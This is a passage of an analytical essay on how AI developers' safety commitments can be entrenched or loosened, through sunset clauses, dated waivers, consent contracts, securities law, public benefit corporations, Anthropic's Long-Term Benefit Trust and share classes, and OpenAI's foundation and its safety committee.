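Supporters of Section 702 tried to attach its renewal to a bill that Congress had to pass, which reform groups said would prevent a separate vote on warrants. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that privacy advocates also accused two senior Democrats of pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress took over. A developer could avoid combining renewal with other decisions by holding a separate vote on each renewal.

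### When renewal becomes routine

In 2001 Congress cut income taxes until the end of 2010. Senate rules made it hard for a simple majority to pass a budget bill that increased deficits beyond ten years, so the end date mainly helped the bill pass. Letting the cuts expire would have raised taxes on most people who paid income tax, and Congress extended the cuts for two years. In January 2013 it made most of them permanent but let the top rate return from 35% to 39.6%, so the deadline did lead Congress to reconsider one part.

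Congress used the same method in its 2017 tax law. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that the law's projected cost was $1.5 trillion over ten years, but would have been $2.2 trillion without end dates. Critics said at the time that the dates hid the true cost, because a later Congress would probably renew the cuts. In 2025 Congress made most of the cuts for individuals permanent.

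A model in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* helps explain why. In it, renewal depends on whether key lawmakers can accept the permanent policy that would return, not on the merits of the temporary one. Few politicians could accept a general tax increase. Company directors would probably behave similarly, renewing almost any exception if the returning red line would force them to withdraw their best-selling product.

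### Jefferson's argument and whole frameworks

Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire. In a September 1789 letter to Madison, he argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that constitutions and laws should last no longer than that. He didn't think the power of repeal was enough, because factions, corruption and other obstacles could keep a bad law in force.

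Madison replied that the living also inherit benefits, some of which earlier generations had gone into debt to provide. He warned that regular expiry would make property insecure, and suggested that people who leave a law in place can be taken to agree to it. He had supported an end date for import duties, so his objection was to making everything expire.

Jefferson was worried about rules that burden people who never agreed to them. By his reasoning, an AI framework might need to expire every year or two, because the directors, the models and the understanding of the risks change quickly. But a red line mostly burdens the company, which can already lift it by an ordinary board vote. Letting it expire would free the company from the limit and remove a protection for the public.

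A developer that required its board to re-adopt the whole framework would also have to decide what happens if the board doesn't vote. If the framework lapsed, directors could remove every red line by doing nothing, although California's law would still require a large developer to have some framework. If the developer barred new releases until the board re-adopted the framework, directors would have a strong reason to vote on time, but they might approve it in a hurry.

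Re-adoption also reopens every commitment at once, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite shows that readers can miss many changes when that happens. It would be safer to carry the old text over unchanged and put each proposed change through the normal amendment procedure.

Some governments require a regular decision about their rules without letting the old ones lapse. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to call a constitutional convention. They refused in 1977, 1997 and 2017, and the existing constitution stayed in force. A scheduled review like this keeps a good rule from disappearing by accident, but it puts less pressure on anyone to reconsider a bad one than an expiry date would.

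### The dates developers set for themselves

The fixed intervals developers now face are for reviews, not expiry. California's law and the EU Code both require developers to reassess their frameworks at least once a year, but a framework stays in force if the reassessment changes nothing. Anthropic has set itself deadlines for Risk Reports and outside compliance checks, but its policy has no end date. It also promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, without specifying how often.

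Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the best public record of how a developer handles the dates it sets for itself. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists seven dated goals that the company had finished or retired by 19 October 2026.

| Goal | First target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Counted as met by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
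| Study extreme security practices, first phase | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Develop policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met by 8 July |
| Build a prototype that links outputs to a model's weights | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October, partly unmet |
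| Match outside testers at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October |

This is a fairly good record, and the last goal is the most convincing because Anthropic had said in advance how it would judge success. It compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions across three generations of safeguards, and the system matched or beat them in all 24 comparisons. The policy goal was easier to meet because Anthropic could decide that a document it had published was enough.

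The data retention goal ended differently. Anthropic had promised that within six weeks of finishing the report, it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May, a few days before the deadline, it announced that it wouldn't, because it was undertaking a major project on data retention and thought its internal processes would keep the work moving without a public date. Anthropic kept its promise, but outsiders now have no date by which to check on the project.

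When Anthropic misses or moves a date, it records this in the Roadmap's log and must also discuss it in a Risk Report. Anthropic writes both documents itself, and GovAI values the transparency they bring but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Moving a date beforehand also has milder consequences than missing it, as the postponed security study shows. Five more goals are due between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027. For one of them, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, Anthropic has promised to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. Other goals could include the same promise, so that the company has to publish something whichever way it decides.

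### Replacing an amendment with a dated waiver

Anthropic already allows temporary exceptions, but without fixed end dates. Under the alignment goal it later retired, the Responsible Scaling Officer could let staff use a model before its audit was complete. Anthropic then had to finish the audit and seek another approval "within a reasonable period of time". Anthropic also promises to try to keep lasting changes to its safeguards from adding significant risk, but the promise doesn't cover temporary changes, and the policy doesn't limit how long a change can count as temporary.

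A dated waiver would close this gap. The company would leave the red line unchanged but permit itself to depart from it for a stated purpose and a fixed time. Lenders often grant borrowers such waivers. The main advantage for AI developers is speed, because a company with an urgent reason could avoid 90 days' notice by accepting an end date.

Anthropic narrowed its insider-theft standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. A temporary waiver would have suited that situation. The table shows how a 90-day waiver might have worked if Anthropic had given its trust a right of consent.

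| Date | Who must act | What the company publishes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | The Responsible Scaling Officer applies; the board and the trust approve | The clause waived, the reason, the models covered and any substitute safeguards | There is no waiver, and the old standard applies to the launch |
| 13 July | The security team reports, and an outside reviewer comments | Whether the company can now meet the old standard | The trust can't consider a renewal |
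| 12 August | The board and the trust decide whether to renew once, for 90 days | The decision and the evidence for it | The old standard returns |
| 10 November | The board and the trust decide on any permanent amendment, after full notice | The proposed text and reasons, at least 90 days earlier | The old standard returns |

If the amendment had carried an expiry date, Anthropic could still have launched on 22 May, but once the amendment expired it would have had to meet the old standard or defend a permanent change in public. Under the actual amendment, the narrower standard stayed in force unless someone acted.

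The company also has to decide what happens to a model that customers are already using when the old standard returns. A strict rule would require Anthropic to withdraw Claude Opus 4 in August, but the board would be under great pressure to renew the waiver. A milder rule would let the model stay available and bar the company from releasing any further model covered by the standard until it met the standard. One model would still have weaker security than the company had promised, which is a real drawback, but the board could plausibly let the waiver end.

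The main danger is that a waiver will be renewed repeatedly. If a waiver is granted for *t* days at a time and each renewal has the same chance *r* of approval, it lasts *t* / (1 − *r*) days on average. A 90-day waiver lasts 180 days on average if each renewal has a 50% chance of approval, and 900 days if the chance is 90%. In the second case, trustees who considered only the first 90 days would underestimate the average length tenfold, much as the end dates on the tax cuts made the cuts look cheaper.

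An end date may also make people less careful about what they approve. Underhill and Ayres randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read proposed laws with or without an end date. The end dates didn't raise support overall, but they made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, without making conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The participants were judging political proposals, so this is only weak evidence about trustees, but a trust might similarly accept a temporary loosening that it would refuse if it were permanent.

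Allowing each waiver to be renewed only once would limit the risk. The limit would also have to cover new waivers of the same commitment, or the company could let one expire and apply for another the next day.

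## Contracts that need an outsider's consent to change

A developer can rewrite its own policy, but a contract gives someone else a legal right to object. Suppose a developer signs an agreement with a group of hospitals, promising not to release any model above a certain biology score until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards. The board could delete the same promise from the developer's safety framework by an ordinary vote, but to change the contract, the developer would need the hospitals' agreement. Without it, the developer would have to keep the promise or risk a lawsuit.

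The hospitals can also give up the promise, for example in return for a discount. The promise ends the day they agree, and the people it protected have no say because they didn't sign the contract.

### Contracts that forbid their own amendment

The two sides could try to prevent this by agreeing at the start that nobody may drop the promise. Courts have mostly dealt with a milder version, a clause that lets the parties change the contract only in signed writing.

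In *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919), the company had sent an employee to the Yukon to investigate mining claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business, and only a signed document could change it. He bought a share in some claims that the company turned out to need. Its president and general manager knew and consented, but not in writing. The company later bought the claims and tried to take his profit, arguing that the consent had to be written. The New York Court of Appeals let him keep it. "Those who make a contract, may unmake it," Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority, and they can also unmake a clause that forbids changes, even orally.

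The UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). Rock rented offices from MWB under a licence that required both sides to sign any change, and had fallen more than £12,000 behind on its payments. The trial judge found that an MWB credit controller had agreed by phone to a slower schedule, but her boss rejected it and MWB locked Rock out. The court held that the phone agreement had no effect because the parties had not signed it. Lord Sumption reasoned that people are free to choose their terms until they make a contract, and afterwards only as far as the contract allows.

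Lord Briggs reached the same result by reasoning closer to Cardozo's. In his view, a clause like this binds as long as either party wants to keep it, but the parties can agree to drop it, even orally, if they make clear that they are doing so. The disagreement matters less for a red line, because under either view two willing parties can end the promise by signing a written agreement.

A writing requirement would still help a little. Lord Sumption mentions that it makes it easier for companies to control which employees can agree to changes, so an account manager couldn't waive a red line in a phone call. It also leaves a document that a court or an auditor could ask to see.

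Giving a third party rights under the contract can partly solve this problem. In American and English law, two parties who make a contract for a third person's benefit can lose the power to change it without that person's consent, typically once the person has accepted the promise or relied on it. A developer could name a safety nonprofit or its own employees as beneficiaries. But companies' lawyers usually add a clause excluding such rights, so a developer would have to be strongly motivated to grant them.

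### How lenders use a right of consent

Loans offer the best evidence of how often outsiders agree to changes. Most large business loans contain covenants, which are promises about the borrower's conduct or finances, such as keeping its debt below a certain multiple of its cash flow. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, studied 1,000 loans made to listed American companies between 1996 and 2005 and found that more than 95% had a financial covenant. If a borrower breaks a covenant, its lenders can demand early repayment and cancel unused credit. A covenant is quite like a red line, except that an outsider can enforce it.

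Borrowers often have many lenders, so debt contracts and laws set thresholds for consent. The U.S. Code's *Directions and waivers by bondholders*, part of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, sets the rules for American corporate bonds.

| Type of debt | Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Loan from several lenders | Minor amendments and waivers | Usually a simple majority |
| Loan from several lenders | Interest rate, repayment dates or collateral | Often every lender, sometimes a supermajority |
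| US corporate bond | Waiving a past default | Holders of a majority by value, unless the bond's terms exclude this |
| US corporate bond | Postponing interest for up to three years | Holders of 75% by value, if the bond's terms allow it |
| US corporate bond | Cutting the principal or interest owed | Each holder affected |
| Government bond with a collective action clause | Core payment terms | Commonly holders of 75% by value, who bind the rest |

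A contract is much harder to change if everyone must consent than if a majority is enough. The average loan in the study had 8.6 lenders. If each of nine equal lenders independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a change, all nine agree only 39% of the time, while a majority agrees almost every time. In a bondholder vote, by law, bonds that belong to the borrower or to companies under common control with it don't count. A developer's contract would need the same rule, or the developer could vote through its affiliates.

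A rule of unanimous consent also lets each bondholder hold out for more money. Argentina defaulted on its debts in 2001, and holders of about 93% of the bonds eventually accepted new ones worth much less. A few funds refused, sued in New York and won, and Argentina settled with them in 2016. Governments now commonly put collective action clauses in their bonds so that a large majority can bind the holdouts to new terms.

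Companies have weakened even rights that cannot be removed without each holder's consent. Education Management Corporation, an American operator of for-profit colleges, restructured its debts over the objections of some noteholders. It left their legal right to payment intact but moved the assets out of the companies that owed them money. A trial court ruled that this broke the 1939 Act because it removed the holders' practical ability to collect, according to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case. The Second Circuit reversed the ruling in 2017, reading the Act as protecting only the legal right to payment (Lopez, O'Neal and colleagues, 2017, *Second Circuit Overturns Expansive Interpretation of Trust Indenture Act, Facilitating Out-of-Court Restructurings*). A developer could similarly honour a red line in one subsidiary while training the dangerous model in another.

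Lenders often agree to changes. Roberts and Sufi could follow about 850 of the loans to maturity or a first renegotiation, and borrowers renegotiated the size, price or length of three quarters of them. For loans meant to last more than a year, the share was over 90%. Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations were related to a default or a broken covenant. The count leaves out amendments that changed only a covenant, so lenders relaxed their terms more often than these figures suggest. Using a different dataset, Roberts found in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or about every nine months.

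### What lenders get in exchange

Lenders usually charge a fee for agreeing to an amendment, and they may also ask for a higher interest rate, more collateral or a smaller credit line. In the 1996–2005 sample, 29% of renegotiations raised the interest margin and 26% lowered it. Borrowers who were doing well could threaten to move to another lender, since most of these loans had no penalty for early repayment.

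Covenants gave lenders more power when borrowers were in trouble. Among renegotiations that left the borrower with worse terms, 21% followed a broken covenant within the previous year, compared with 5% of those that left it with better terms. So a covenant often leads the lender to renegotiate when the loan has become riskier, but it doesn't necessarily stop the borrower from doing what it wants.

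Some of this flexibility is useful. *Long-run Performance of Debt Renegotiations* reports that companies that renegotiated had 13% higher stock returns over the next three years than similar companies that didn't. However, lenders may have been more willing to renegotiate with companies that had good prospects. A red-line contract would probably need regular changes too, because tests become outdated faster than loans do.

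This is harder to apply to AI because someone holding a developer's promise would bear only a small part of the risk. Like a lender, they would charge enough for their consent to cover their own risk, but not everyone else's. In the earlier example, releasing a model without a safeguard carried an expected loss of $100 million, while waiting had come to cost the company $300 million. If the hospitals would suffer a thousandth of the loss, their share would be $100,000. The developer could offer them $1 million to waive the red line, which would leave both sides better off, while everyone else would bear the remaining $99.9 million.

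### Hostages and forfeits

A developer could strengthen a promise by handing over something it would lose by breaking it. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson compared this kind of commitment to the old practice of exchanging hostages, and argued that businesses do something similar when they invest in equipment that is useful for only one customer.

He also pointed out that a hostage can tempt the person who receives it. A king who loves two daughters equally should send the one the other king is less likely to want to keep. The ideal hostage is precious to the giver and worth little to the receiver. If a developer deposits $1 billion that its counterparty keeps after a breach, the counterparty has a reason to claim breaches that didn't happen. It would be better if the money went to a charity that neither side controls.

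If a developer would save $300 million by breaking a red line and the holder has a 50% chance of proving the breach, the forfeit must exceed $600 million to deter it. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment that is far above a reasonable estimate of the holder's loss, because they treat it as a penalty, and the hospitals' loss would be small or hard to show. If the developer deposits the money beforehand, the holder doesn't have to collect it, but the developer could still sue to get it back.

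Some companies have instead agreed to pay more interest on their debt if they break a commitment. Enel, an Italian power company, sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed a target for cutting emissions. It missed the 2023 target and paid the higher rate. The same increase on $10 billion of debt would cost $25 million a year, which a company would readily pay to avoid a $300 million delay.

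A forfeit can't by itself stop a developer from paying the holder to waive the red line. The developer keeps its deposit if the holder agrees in writing that the red line no longer applies, so the contract would also have to ban payments for consent.

### A sketch of a red-line contract

A contract meant to protect a red line would need roughly these terms:

- **Counterparty.** Several unrelated organisations hold the promise, and the developer needs all of them to agree to a loosening. None of them owns shares in the developer.
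- **Trigger.** The developer, or any company it controls, trains, uses or releases a model that scores above a stated level on a named test without a stated safeguard in place.
- **Proof.** An evaluator chosen by both sides runs the test and reports to the holders. If the developer refuses access, the model counts as having crossed the line.
- **Remedy.** The holders can ask a court to order the developer to stop. A deposit goes to charity if the developer goes ahead anyway.
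- **Amendment.** A loosening takes a signed document, 90 days' notice and publication, and nobody may pay for consent.

The remedy is the weakest part of these contracts. A court normally awards money for the holder's own loss, which here might be almost nothing, and it can refuse to order the company to stop. A judge would have more reason to grant that order if the contract described the harm to the public and both sides accepted that money wouldn't repair it. The rule on access also matters, because without it most outsiders would struggle to prove anything about an unreleased model.

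The contract would also make its own mistakes hard to correct. If the named test turned out to measure the wrong thing, the developer could still adopt a stricter one voluntarily, but it would need every holder's consent to stop using the old one.

### Who would hold the promise

Large customers have the most obvious leverage. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, two business clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. But customers want capable models soon, so they would be tempted to let a developer weaken a red line in return for earlier access. A hospital or a bank that feared being blamed for an accident might be less willing to consent, though losing its business would matter less to the developer.

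Insurers lose money when a model causes harm, so they have a better reason to enforce, but their losses stop at the policy limit. An insurer that covers $500 million of a $100 billion disaster bears half a percent of the loss. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges it may not be able to insure itself adequately.

Investors and lenders already have strong contracts with developers, but these mostly create pressure to loosen red lines. The New Republic reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy about $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade and can't cancel most of it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that much of the company's revenue depends on usage while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could lead to a default. A lender facing that risk would probably welcome an early model release.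 A shareholder who expected to live through a catastrophe might not, but would rarely have the right to block the release.

A developer can make its promises to public officials, as OpenAI did in its agreement with state attorneys general. Regulators have no product to sell, but their priorities can change after an election, and other government departments may want the model.

Rival developers understand the technology and would be quick to report a breach. But two rivals that have promised each other to keep the same red line may both profit from dropping it, and they can agree to do so. They could also use the promise to delay a competitor, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

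The best holder of a consent right would be an organization whose only job is to refuse changes. Many American landowners sign conservation easements, which give a land trust the right to prevent building on their land, even after they sell it. The trust exists to protect land, so a housing developer's money is less tempting to it. A nonprofit set up to protect AI companies' red lines could work the same way, provided those companies didn't fund it.

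### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to remove limits on the department's use of Claude so that it could use the model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected to two of those uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The limits concerned uses rather than a model's dangerous abilities, but removing them still required Anthropic's agreement.

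After negotiations failed, President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that, days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) values the collapsed contract at $200 million.

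Anthropic filed two lawsuits and got conflicting rulings. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The department then stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, but the California ruling against the government's wider restrictions remained in place. In early October Anthropic could still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to take the case.

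Anthropic's right to refuse kept the two limits in place, but using it lost the company a large customer and led to a long legal fight. The right did less to prevent the uses themselves, because Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, and a contract with Anthropic can't bind that supplier.

The dispute also counts against relying on a government department to hold a red line. The department wanted the two limits removed, and it could punish the company in ways no ordinary customer could. If Anthropic had promised the department to keep the limits, the two parties could have cancelled that promise by agreement.

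### Promises to people who buy shares

Selling shares to the public gives another group of outsiders legal rights. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses from a company if its registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus, had a material falsehood or omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Liability can be far larger than the fines in AI law. If a company sells $10 billion of shares, and the price falls by 10% when investors learn that it never followed a red line described in its prospectus, it could owe up to $1 billion. That is a thousand times California's maximum fine for a single violation. Directors can be liable too, so they have a personal reason to check that the safety section is true.

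The law penalises false statements, and a company that honestly describes a red line and loosens it a year later hasn't made a false statement. Later statements to investors can also lead to lawsuits, but generally only if the company misled investors deliberately or recklessly, and the investors must also have lost money. If loosening a red line lets a company launch early and its shares rise, its shareholders have no loss to sue over.

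The easiest way to avoid contradicting a prospectus is to promise little in it. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October 2026 filing to risks, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic won't unilaterally slow development. Such warnings inform investors, but also make it harder to argue later that the company promised anything firmer.

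Securities law is better at making companies disclose facts than at keeping their red lines in place. When Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, it disclosed this in an amended prospectus. Its own policy might eventually have led it to publish this anyway, but a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to correct its prospectus before anyone buys.

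## Charters, trusts and foundations that lock a company's mission

A company's charter, which shareholders accept when they buy shares, states the company's purpose and can determine who elects its directors. A board ordinarily can't change the charter without a shareholder vote, so it seems suited to promises meant to last. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used their corporate charters to protect a mission. These provisions mainly fix the company's purpose and how its directors are chosen, which affects red lines only indirectly.

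### Public benefit corporations

Since 2013 Delaware has let companies become public benefit corporations (PBCs). Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. Directors of a PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the named benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity."

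The directors decide how to strike the balance. Delaware courts accept their decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. If a board kept a red line that delayed a launch and cost $300 million, investors who sued would probably lose. If the board instead dropped the red line after discussing the danger to the public, anyone who sued would probably lose too. The PBC form therefore protects directors who want to keep a red line but does little to stop them from dropping it.

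Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests against the public's. In a listed company, they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $111.50 a share, the price at which Anthropic's stock began trading, $2 million is about 18,000 shares, which many funds could easily afford. People harmed by a model can't sue on these grounds, because the company's public benefit purpose doesn't give directors a duty to them. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, writing that this corporate form permits directors to weigh public interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders.

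Leaving the form has also become easier.

| Period | Vote needed to drop the public benefit purpose |
|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Two thirds of every class of shares, including non-voting ones |
| 2015–2020 | Two thirds of the voting shares |
| Since 2020 | A majority of the voting shares, unless the charter sets a higher bar |

Delaware also made it easier to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) over the same years. In 2013, an existing company needed approval from 90% of its shares to convert, and now it needs only a majority. Few large companies had used the form before 2020, but several have listed as PBCs since then. This increase fits the worry that companies avoid commitments they can't leave, although easier entry may explain it just as well.

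A company can also give up benefit corporation status with little public notice. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024, but the change became widely known only in August 2025.

A company's purpose can change while its legal form stays the same. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's 2021 charter promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions reworded this. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the missing word matters much, because OpenAI has other safety obligations. He is probably right, and it is hard to see how that one word could have stopped a release.

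### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic thought the PBC form was too weak by itself, because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. In 2023 it created a new kind of shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and gave it a special class of stock, Class T. The stock has almost no financial value, but it lets the trust's five trustees elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees were to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three.

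Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can request any information they reasonably need for their work, but the company can withhold some, such as customers' confidential data. The company must give them advance notice of certain major actions.

The trustees affect red lines indirectly, by choosing directors who vote on the safety framework. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. If a director they chose votes to loosen a red line, the trustees can replace that director, but the red line stays loosened until a new majority restores it.

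A vacancy can also weaken a trust's control of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October. The trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but one of those four had been empty since May, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's three directors had opposed loosening a red line and the other three had favoured it, Amodei could have decided the matter. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

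### The override

When it created the trust, Anthropic also gave shareholders a way around it. Morley and colleagues list three ways to amend the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the directors agree, which was possible only until the trustees gained the power to elect a board majority.
- A supermajority of shareholders makes the change without the trustees' consent.

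Anthropic calls the last of these a failsafe. It expected to get some of the design wrong, and it didn't want trustees to be able to block every correction. The required supermajority grows as the trust gains power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer changes by then and to have more at stake.

This entrenchment tightens on a schedule, and a developer could do the same with a safety framework. It could require only a simple majority to loosen a red line while the tests are new, then raise the threshold every year. The weakness in Anthropic's version is that the public didn't know how large the supermajorities were. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay first published on the site AI Lab Watch, argues that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

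Fried told Fortune that the override makes the arrangement workable because trustees who fear removal won't go too far (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). His argument works well for ordinary business disputes but less well for a red line, which is supposed to hold when investors most want it gone. At that point, the trustees would have the most reason to back down.

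By 2026 it was also unclear which document contained the override. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and related contracts all followed the same amendment procedure. But loops found no clause in the September 2026 charter that let shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. From this, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

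### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares, priced at $83, opened 34% higher. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

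The filing set out five classes of stock. The table is based on the filing and on interpretations of it by Mowshowitz and by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | No end date |
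| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No end date |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of all other directors | When fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
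| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | When Class F ends |

The founders' new power comes from the Class F share. The seven founders vote among themselves on how to use it, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, the share is voted in proportion to the Class A votes. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute it, and the founders would keep it even if they gave away almost all their other stock.

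Unlike the trustees, the founders have a financial stake. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, counting some options and, for Dario Amodei, shares he votes on behalf of others. At the opening price, each holding was worth roughly $27 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which reduces but doesn't remove their personal temptation to loosen a red line before a launch. The remaining 20% would still be worth about $5.4 billion, and people also care how much they can give away.

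The override seems to survive in a different form. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the LTBT if the employees vote with them, and says that employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If so, the power to overrule the trustees now lies mainly with Anthropic's founders and employees, and outside investors may have lost the kill switch that Fried praised in June. If the old supermajority still counts general votes, public shareholders cannot reach it without the founders, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of those votes.

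This may help protect a red line from investor pressure. It helps much less against pressure from inside the company, such as from a founder who believes a rival is about to overtake Anthropic. Employees would then be the main check. Many joined partly for the company's safety mission, but they also own stock and work on the launches that a red line would delay.

Classes E and F will end together once enough founders have left, while Class T has no end date, so the trust will probably be weakest in the next few years and strongest later. This timing is bad for red lines if the most dangerous models arrive soon.

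According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, under the filing the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. If the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions protecting its public benefit purpose, but the new holder could choose directors who interpret that purpose loosely.

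Who the trustees are matters as much as what powers they have. The original five included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, but by October 2026 only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained. The other trustees then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They could hire experts, but a trustee who can't tell whether a change loosens a rule or clarifies it will depend on the people proposing the change.

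### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board brought him back within days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff.

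In OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint all the PBC's directors. This gives the foundation more power over the board than Anthropic's trust, which elects only a majority of directors. Because of its large shareholding, the foundation also has more money to spend on its charitable work when a launch succeeds.

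The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied that the nonprofit was not giving away charitable assets. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions on safety:

- When the PBC's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
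- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair sits on the foundation's board but only observes the PBC's.
- The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

The last condition comes closer than anything else in these arrangements to protecting a red line. If OpenAI's management doubled the score at which it treats a model as dangerous, and then proposed to release a model just below the new limit, the committee could still refuse the release. It wouldn't have to show that the model had crossed any threshold, so loosening the Preparedness Framework wouldn't remove its veto. But the committee can also choose not to act, and the old threshold would no longer prompt it to.

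Fried doubts that the committee would use its power. He argues that OpenAI's directors are not much more constrained than they were in 2023, that Altman selected the current board, and that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board. A director who has approved a launch plan on one board is unlikely to block it on the other. The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board and, even as the only dissenter, could at least demand reasons.

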